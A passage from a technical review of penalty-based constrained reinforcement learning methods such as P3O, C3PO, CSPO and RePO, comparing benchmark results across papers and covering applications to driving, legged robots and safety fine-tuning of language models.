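On both tasks, P3O earned less reward than an agent could earn at the same cost by randomly choosing, before each episode, whether to follow the unconstrained PPO policy or stand still. This again assumes that standing still adds no reward or cost. On PointGoal, following PPO in about a third of episodes would match P3O's cost of 17.1 and earn a reward of 9.0, compared with P3O's 5.7. On RacecarCircle, an agent that matched P3O's cost in this way would earn 2.7, three times as much as P3O.

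Like P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID multiplier fell short of the coin-toss mixture on PointGoal. PPO-Lagrangian earned 9.4, while the mixture would earn 11.8 at the same cost, and the PID multiplier earned 6.1 against 11.4. A fault specific to the hinge penalty can't explain all three results. All three methods are first-order and weight the cost in the policy loss, and any of them may learn to avoid hazards before it learns to reach the goal. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes another trust-region method, warns that recovery from over-cautious behaviour is difficult once penalties have grown, particularly when costs are rare or binary. Unsuitable settings are another possible cause.

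Zhang and colleagues also ran P3O on PointGoal in 2022, with the same limit and number of training steps, but they used an earlier version of the task suite and published only training curves. They reported that P3O handled the task, whereas CPO got a high return by violating the limit. P3O's failure in the later test may therefore depend on the implementation.

The other two tasks reveal little about P3O. On PointPush, even unconstrained PPO earned only 0.9, so most methods failed to learn the task with or without a limit. On CarButton, the coin toss would earn 1.2 at a cost of exactly 25, and the only method that met the limit earned less.

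### Does C3PO improve on P3O?

C3PO, which penalizes an update for using too much of the remaining cost budget, earned rewards of 23.8 on PointGoal and 25.9 on RacecarCircle, far more than P3O on both. But its cost on PointGoal was 37.9. An agent that followed C3PO's policy only part of the time and otherwise stood still, so that its average cost fell to 25, would earn about 15.7, which is less than C-TRPO earned at a lower cost.

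Milosevic and colleagues write that C3PO keeps to the constraints more strictly than earlier PPO-style penalty methods, but their detailed results don't support this for P3O. Each method exceeded the cost limit on two of the eight tasks, P3O by 2.0 on HalfCheetah and 15.9 on CarButton, and C3PO by 12.9 on PointGoal and 28.4 on CarButton. Average cost over all eight tasks was 19.0 for P3O and 19.5 for C3PO.

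The claim rests on a different average, the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. This reduces the influence of a few unusual runs, but for costs, the highest quarter can contain the violations that matter. With eight tasks, discarding the two highest task averages removes both of C3PO's violations. The interquartile mean of the task costs is 14.6 for C3PO and 16.8 for P3O, which reverses the order of the two methods. Milosevic and colleagues pooled individual runs instead of task averages, so their exact figures may differ, but the same problem applies.

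The rewards also don't show which part of C3PO helped. It uses a moving threshold, a penalty factor of 30 instead of 20, and a schedule that raises the factor during training. A low factor early in training might alone have let the agent learn to reach the goal. Running P3O with the same schedule would separate the schedule's effect from the moving threshold's, but Milosevic and colleagues report no such test.

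### CSPO and IP3O

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. CSPO combines a learned multiplier with a correction scaled to the steepness of the cost. They used five runs per method and reported the interquartile mean over the last 100 training epochs. On Hopper, P3O was in the middle of the group, earning a reward of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4. CSPO earned 1,692, the PID multiplier 1,579, and PPO-Lagrangian 607. All four stayed within the cost limit of 25.

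CSPO had the highest reward within the limit on most tasks, but some of its leads are small. On PointGoal it earned 23.8 ± 0.8, compared with 23.1 ± 0.4 for APPO, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. On PointButton it earned 10.2 ± 0.2, compared with 9.1 ± 1.7 for PPO-Lagrangian. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and both differences are within the combined uncertainty. The paper's claim that CSPO outperforms every baseline on navigation tasks is true of the averages, but the evidence for a real advantage on these two tasks is weak.

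CSPO did worse on HalfCheetah. Its reward was 2,008, compared with 2,871 for FOCOPS at a cost of 20.3 and 2,749 for C-TRPO at a cost of 15.3, which was almost the same as CSPO's. The conference poster by Belouadah and colleagues compares CSPO with the best baseline on six tasks but omits HalfCheetah. It also gives the best baseline reward on Hopper as 1,559, although the paper reports 1,597 for C-TRPO within the cost limit. The poster therefore makes CSPO look somewhat better than the full results do.

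*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests IP3O, which adds a small bonus for staying below the limit, on three groups of simulated tasks. It presents the results as training curves and bar charts, so exact scores are hard to compare. According to the paper, IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the running tasks and on the tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, a separate suite. On Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, its violations were slightly higher than the best method's.

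The paper contradicts itself on the navigation results. It first states that IP3O consistently kept to the constraints better than the baselines, then that the learned policy often broke them in return for much higher reward. The second statement fits the setting used for these tasks, which gave only a small bonus for safety.

The paper also reports that P3O and IPO earned less reward than they could have on the running tasks. It attributes this to the sudden change in the gradient near the limit but doesn't test that explanation separately. By contrast, Milosevic and colleagues found that P3O had the best reward within the limit on Ant and almost the best on HalfCheetah. In a multi-agent driving simulation, a version of IP3O earned about as much reward as the multi-agent version of P3O, so that test shows no clear gain in reward from the bonus.

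### The same baseline in different papers

A baseline is an existing method that researchers run for comparison. Its score would be similar in every paper if it depended only on the algorithm and the task. Milosevic et al. and Belouadah et al. ran several of the same baselines with the same cost limit and number of training steps. Costs are again in brackets.

| Method and task | Milosevic and colleagues | Belouadah and colleagues |
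|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal | 9.4 (22.5) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, HalfCheetah | 3,033 (23.2) | 1,841 (24.6) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Hopper | 240 (38.8) | 607 (22.6) |
| P3O, Hopper | 1,633 (14.6) | 1,255 (24.4) |
| PID multiplier, PointGoal | 6.1 (21.8) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CPO, PointGoal | 20.4 (28.2) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| CPO, Hopper | 1,696 (25.7) | 1,639 (28.1) |
| C-TRPO, PointGoal | 19.3 (23.3) | 19.3 (24.8) |
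| C-TRPO, HalfCheetah | 2,841 (12.1) | 2,749 (15.3) |

PPO-Lagrangian's reward on PointGoal more than doubles from the first paper to the second, at nearly the same cost. It earned half as much reward as C-TRPO in the first paper but more than C-TRPO in the second. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian's reward is higher in the first paper, so neither paper consistently favored it.

The settings or the code probably differed between the two papers in some way that affected PPO-Lagrangian much more than the other methods. A difference in the PointGoal task itself is unlikely to explain the gap, because C-TRPO and the PID multiplier scored almost the same in both papers. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, at least for PointGoal, where the gap of 12.4 is several times the uncertainty in either paper.

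The trust-region methods' scores varied least in these examples. C-TRPO's result is especially useful because a group proposing a competing method got almost the same scores as Milosevic and colleagues, who developed C-TRPO. *SB-TRPO* argues that CPO often learns slowly and earns low reward in difficult environments because it tries to stay feasible at every update. On PointGoal, however, both papers show CPO with a fairly high reward and a cost slightly above the limit, so its main problem there was safety rather than slow learning.

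P3O's two Hopper results differ by almost 400, but this comparison is less informative because the 1,255 has a 95% interval of ± 246 and the two setups differed. Belouadah and colleagues used the OmniSafe library, where the P3O loss differs from the published one. They also allowed a KL divergence of 0.02 per update, twice the original value, and used 64 units per network layer instead of 255. Many other settings were the same, including the penalty factor of 20 and the clipping range.

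Results on whether a method is safe can differ even between two papers that both use OmniSafe and set the same cost limit of 25. The IP3O paper reports that FOCOPS and PCPO earned more reward than IP3O on Ant and HalfCheetah but struggled to find a feasible policy. In the results of Belouadah and colleagues, FOCOPS met the limit on HalfCheetah with a higher reward than CSPO, and PCPO met it on Ant with an average cost of 18.5.

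### Tuning, averaging and chance

Researchers usually know their own method best and have the strongest reason to tune it. For CSPO and IP3O, the main safety setting was adjusted for each group of tasks, while Belouadah and colleagues kept P3O's penalty factor at 20 throughout. Tuning this way is reasonable when the goal is to solve a particular task, but a comparison is fair only if the baselines are tuned with similar care. P3O's results might have improved with a separate penalty factor for navigation.

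Most of these papers report that the new method does best overall. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, FCPO, beats its baselines on both reward and constraint satisfaction in most tasks. Milosevic and colleagues make more modest claims, acknowledging that C3PO doesn't beat the trust-region methods on every task.

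A paper's ranking of its baselines may be more trustworthy than its finding about which method is best, because the researchers have less reason to favour one baseline over another. On that basis, the results of Milosevic and colleagues are good evidence that P3O can compete on locomotion. P3O's PointGoal result would also count against it, but PPO-Lagrangian scored much higher in the other paper, which shows that a baseline can also do badly because of how it was set up.

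The time of measurement also affects the results. Milosevic and colleagues measured the final policy, which is what a designer would deploy after stopping at a fixed time. But if the cost swings around the limit, the result depends on where in the swing training ends. Belouadah and colleagues used the last 100 of 500 epochs, which gives a steadier measure of the algorithm but doesn't describe any single policy.

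They use the interquartile mean, which can again hide violations. Suppose a method has a cost of 24 in three quarters of the epochs and 60 in the rest. The interquartile mean is 24, within the limit of 25, because it discards every epoch with a cost of 60. The ordinary mean is 33. Ignoring unusual results may be sensible for reward, but a safety test should include the high costs.

Five runs per method are enough to detect a failure as large as P3O's on RacecarCircle, but not to rank methods whose scores are close. On Hopper, reducing the uncertainty in P3O's reward from 246 to 50 would take about 120 runs, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

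## Where has the penalty method been used outside the standard benchmarks?

Researchers have used hinge penalties to train simulated cars, walking robots and language models. In these applications the designer usually wants no violations, rather than a budget of 25 per episode. A limit on the average is then too weak, because safe cases can offset dangerous ones. Some of these methods therefore apply the penalty to each case separately.

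### Driving: a penalty in every state

SafeRL-Kit, the driving toolkit from Zhang and colleagues, includes a method called Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which limits the expected future cost from every state. Each state then has its own Lagrange multiplier, and a neural network $\lambda(s)$ estimates them. For a state $s$ in which the policy chooses action $a$, the loss is

$$-Q_R(s,a)+\lambda(s)\,\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big),$$

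where two further networks, $Q_R$ and $Q_C$, predict future reward and cost. Training the policy lowers this loss, while training the multiplier network raises it. The toolkit's own method, exact penalty optimization, drops the multiplier network and uses

$$-Q_R(s,a)+\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;Q_C(s,a)-d\big).$$

P3O applies its hinge to the average cost, whereas this loss applies a hinge in each state. Suppose $d=0.1$ and the predicted cost is 0 in half of the states and 0.2 in the other half. The average equals the limit, so a hinge on the average would be zero, but with $\kappa=5$ this loss adds 0.5 in each of the riskier states.

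The method is also off-policy, so it can learn from stored data that earlier policies produced. It needs no importance ratios or clipping, because its gradient comes from how the two predictions change with the action.

Zhang and colleagues gave each unsafe step a cost of 1 and used $d=0.1$ and $\kappa=5$. In SpeedLimit, a simple task with 500-step episodes, a race car earns reward for driving along an avenue but must stay below 1.5 metres per second. In MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, a car must reach its destination without colliding or leaving the road, in traffic twice as dense as in the original version. The averages over five runs were:

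| Method | SpeedLimit reward | SpeedLimit unsafe steps | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer (corrects each action) | 652 | 76.3 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL (hands over to a recovery policy) | 624 | 187.1 | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian, one multiplier | 566 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| FAC, multiplier network | 632 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Exact penalty | 685 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

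The exact penalty had the best averages on SpeedLimit. On MetaDrive, it succeeded more often than FAC but had more unsafe steps. The difference in success is within the uncertainty, and the difference in unsafe steps only slightly exceeds it. These results suggest that one fixed penalty factor can do about as well as a network of multipliers.

No method reached the goal of zero unsafe steps. If the 5.4 unsafe steps on SpeedLimit were spread evenly over the episode, the discounted future cost would be about 1.1, over ten times the limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the cost may not converge if $\kappa$ is too small, but that the learning curves were almost identical once $\kappa$ was large enough. They recommend values above 5. FAC was much more sensitive to its multiplier's learning rate.

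### Legged robots in simulation

In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared P3O with four other first-order methods on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot. The simulated robot had to follow speed commands on flat ground without moving any joint faster than 6 radians per second. The researchers also introduced normalized P3O, which rescales the offset along with the cost advantages. They set the cost limit to zero for both P3O and its normalized version.

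| Method | Penalty factor $\kappa$ | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | – | 24.96 | 533 |
| P3O | 1 | 25.23 | 61.8 |
| P3O | 10 | 25.19 | 5.2 |
| P3O | 30 | 24.88 | 3.0 |
| P3O | 60 | 24.71 | 1.3 |
| P3O | 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| Normalized P3O | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, best setting | – | 23.68 | 0.99 |

This is a rare sweep of P3O's penalty factor by an independent group. Raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 120 removed 98% of the violations and lowered the reward by 4%. But the cost limit was zero, so all cost counted as excess and the hinge acted almost like a fixed weight. The sweep therefore provides little evidence of how P3O behaves around a positive limit.

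Normalized P3O did well at the first setting Lee and colleagues tried. Its lead over P3O with $\kappa=120$ is small compared with the spread of the results, but it needed less tuning. As violations become rare, the cost advantages shrink, and without normalization their gradient shrinks too. Normalization counteracts this by giving the cost more weight as its advantages shrink.

A zero limit causes problems for the rival methods. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can only rise, because the measured excess is never negative. In two of its five settings, the reward fell below 2. IPO's logarithmic barrier is undefined at a limit of zero, so Lee and colleagues gave it a small positive limit, which allowed some violations by design. These problems may help explain why *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), another study of legged robots, found instead that its policies performed better with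 IPO than with P3O, at a similar computation time.

*CaT*, which cuts off future reward when the robot breaks a constraint, reports that its method earned more reward than normalized P3O and kept to the torque limits better. That test was also in simulation, and its version of normalized P3O used a modified set of constraints.

Lee and colleagues also varied the cost function. A cost of 1 whenever any joint moved too fast led to 0.53 violations per episode, with an average excess of 1.02. A cost equal to the square of the excess speed led to 2.77 violations per episode, but the average excess fell to 0.64. A designer who worries about large excess speeds may therefore prefer the squared cost.

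### Legged robots on hardware

Lee and colleagues chose normalized P3O for their real robot, which has wheels at the ends of its legs. They trained the policy in simulation on rough ground, with constraints on joint speed, joint torque, hip angles, abrupt changes in joint commands, and contact between the ground and any part except the wheels. They limited joint speed to 6 radians per second, although the joints can reach about 8, and torque to 75 newton-metres out of about 100, so a slight breach of a training limit would not overload the hardware.

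The comparison policy was trained with ordinary PPO, with penalties for the same violations subtracted from its reward. When the robots drove over a block 20 centimetres high, the normalized P3O policy slowed down before the drop, while the PPO policy sped up. The normalized P3O policy broke the joint-speed limit in two short peaks but stayed within the torque limit. The PPO policy broke the limits much more often. In a sideways walking test at top speed, the normalized P3O policy took longer, slower strides and again had fewer joint-speed violations. It followed the commanded speed about as closely as the PPO policy did.

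These tests show that a policy trained with the penalty can work on a real machine. They are weaker evidence about how often the policy breaks its limits, because Lee and colleagues plot the violations but give no counts for the hardware.

They raised the penalty factor during training because policies otherwise settled too early. The factor starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.2 after about 1,700 iterations, whereas the P3O paper recommends 20 for normalized advantages, which is 100 times the latter value. The simulated comparison used $\kappa=1$, so this schedule was probably used to train the hardware policy. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the conference version of the study, covers three robot models.

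More recent robot work provides only limited support for the penalty method. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-centimetre-tall humanoid robot to walk using little energy. One constraint limited motor energy to 60 joules per 24-second episode at a speed of 0.1 metres per second, and another required the left and right legs to move symmetrically. In simulation, over ten random seeds, P3O met both constraints but took longer to converge than PPO-Lagrangian, so they used PPO-Lagrangian on the real robot. They tried P3O only with $\kappa=1$ for both constraints, and a larger factor might have made it converge as quickly. They also found that training became less stable as they added constraints.

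Robotics papers that cite P3O don't always use its hinge penalty. *Arm-Constrained Curriculum Learning for Loco-Manipulation of the Wheel-Legged Robot* (2024) names P3O as its method, but its printed objective has a logarithmic barrier, like IPO's.

### Why a language model can be safe only on average

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers supplies the reward. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a cost model that scores harmfulness, giving unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a cost of zero or less. It aims to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its original version.

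The method uses a Lagrange multiplier with PPO. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that also handle images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $J_C$ stands for the average cost in excess of the limit, estimated with a moving average. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also slows the response when $\lambda$ is small. For small updates, $\lambda$ changes by about $\alpha\lambda^2J_C$, so it moves a hundred times more slowly at 0.1 than at 1. The policy loss combines the reward and cost terms with weights 1 and $\lambda$, and then divides by $1+\lambda$, as *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) sets out.

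The same $\lambda$ applies to every prompt. Once the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, even if many individual answers are still unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

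A limit on average cost gives weaker protection for answers than for robot tasks, because the costs of answers can be negative and Markov's inequality doesn't apply to negative costs. If 90 out of 100 answers have a cost of 1 and the other ten have a cost of −9, the average is zero even though 90 of the answers are unsafe.

### Penalizing each unsafe answer

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), puts the hinge inside the average. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $R$ and cost $C$, it maximizes

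$$\mathbb E\big[R(x,y)-\kappa\max\big(0,\,C(x,y)\big)\big]$$

minus the usual KL penalty. In the two-prompt example, a hinge on the average cost would be zero, but the average of the two hinges is 2.5. Making the first answer even safer can't reduce that amount.

RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe answers according to the cost model. For safe answers, it uses only the reward objective. For unsafe answers, it subtracts $\kappa$ times the cost objective from the reward objective and divides the result by $1+\kappa$. It can't classify answers by their cost advantages, because an advantage only compares an answer with the model's usual behaviour, and an answer can be less harmful than usual but still unsafe.

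Peng and colleagues write the penalty factor as $\lambda$, but it isn't a Lagrange multiplier. It rises after each batch in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a cap, and never falls, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier falls whenever the average cost is within the limit.

RePO's stated goal is for every answer to be safe. But a language model that samples from its full range of outputs gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so a finite penalty factor can make unsafe answers rarer but can't eliminate them.

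Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. They measured the change in helpfulness relative to the starting model, and used GPT-4 to judge safety on a different mix of prompts from the one they used with the cost model.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
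| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

The Safe RLHF results illustrate safety compensation. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was far below zero, but the same cost model classified nearly a quarter of the answers as unsafe. RePO reduced this share to about 9%.

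The cost model's percentages are probably too favourable, because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4 also favoured RePO, but still judged more than a quarter of its answers unsafe. The comparison with Safe RLHF involves other differences besides the hinge, although Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of the hinge alone. RePO also sets its penalty factor by a different rule, and for Alpaca-7B they used a Safe RLHF model that other researchers had already trained. The results therefore support the whole method more strongly than they support the hinge by itself.

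### A fixed penalty on the average cost

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a penalty much closer to P3O's, with a fixed factor and a single hinge on the average cost. They state that it doesn't enforce safety for each answer. But their cost scores lie between 0 and 1, so very safe answers can't have large negative costs. By Markov's inequality, an average cost of 0.05 would allow at most a tenth of answers to score 0.5 or more.

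If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a penalty factor of at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the excess cost of the optimal policy below $\varepsilon$, because a policy can't gain more reward from breaking the limit than the whole range of rewards, $2R_{\max}$. This argument doesn't need convexity. Pandit and colleagues state the theorem with $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, which is half the factor the argument requires. They choose a moderate factor by experiment and don't use $R_{\max}$, so the guarantee doesn't cover their trained model.

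In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, it gave 106 safe answers, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, as judged by the team's own cost model. The team had also replaced the cost model used in training with one trained on labelled examples that included jailbreaks, so the improvement could come from better cost scores, the penalty, or both.

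*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other safe fine-tuning methods that change the constraint, either to require safety with high confidence or to cover the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.
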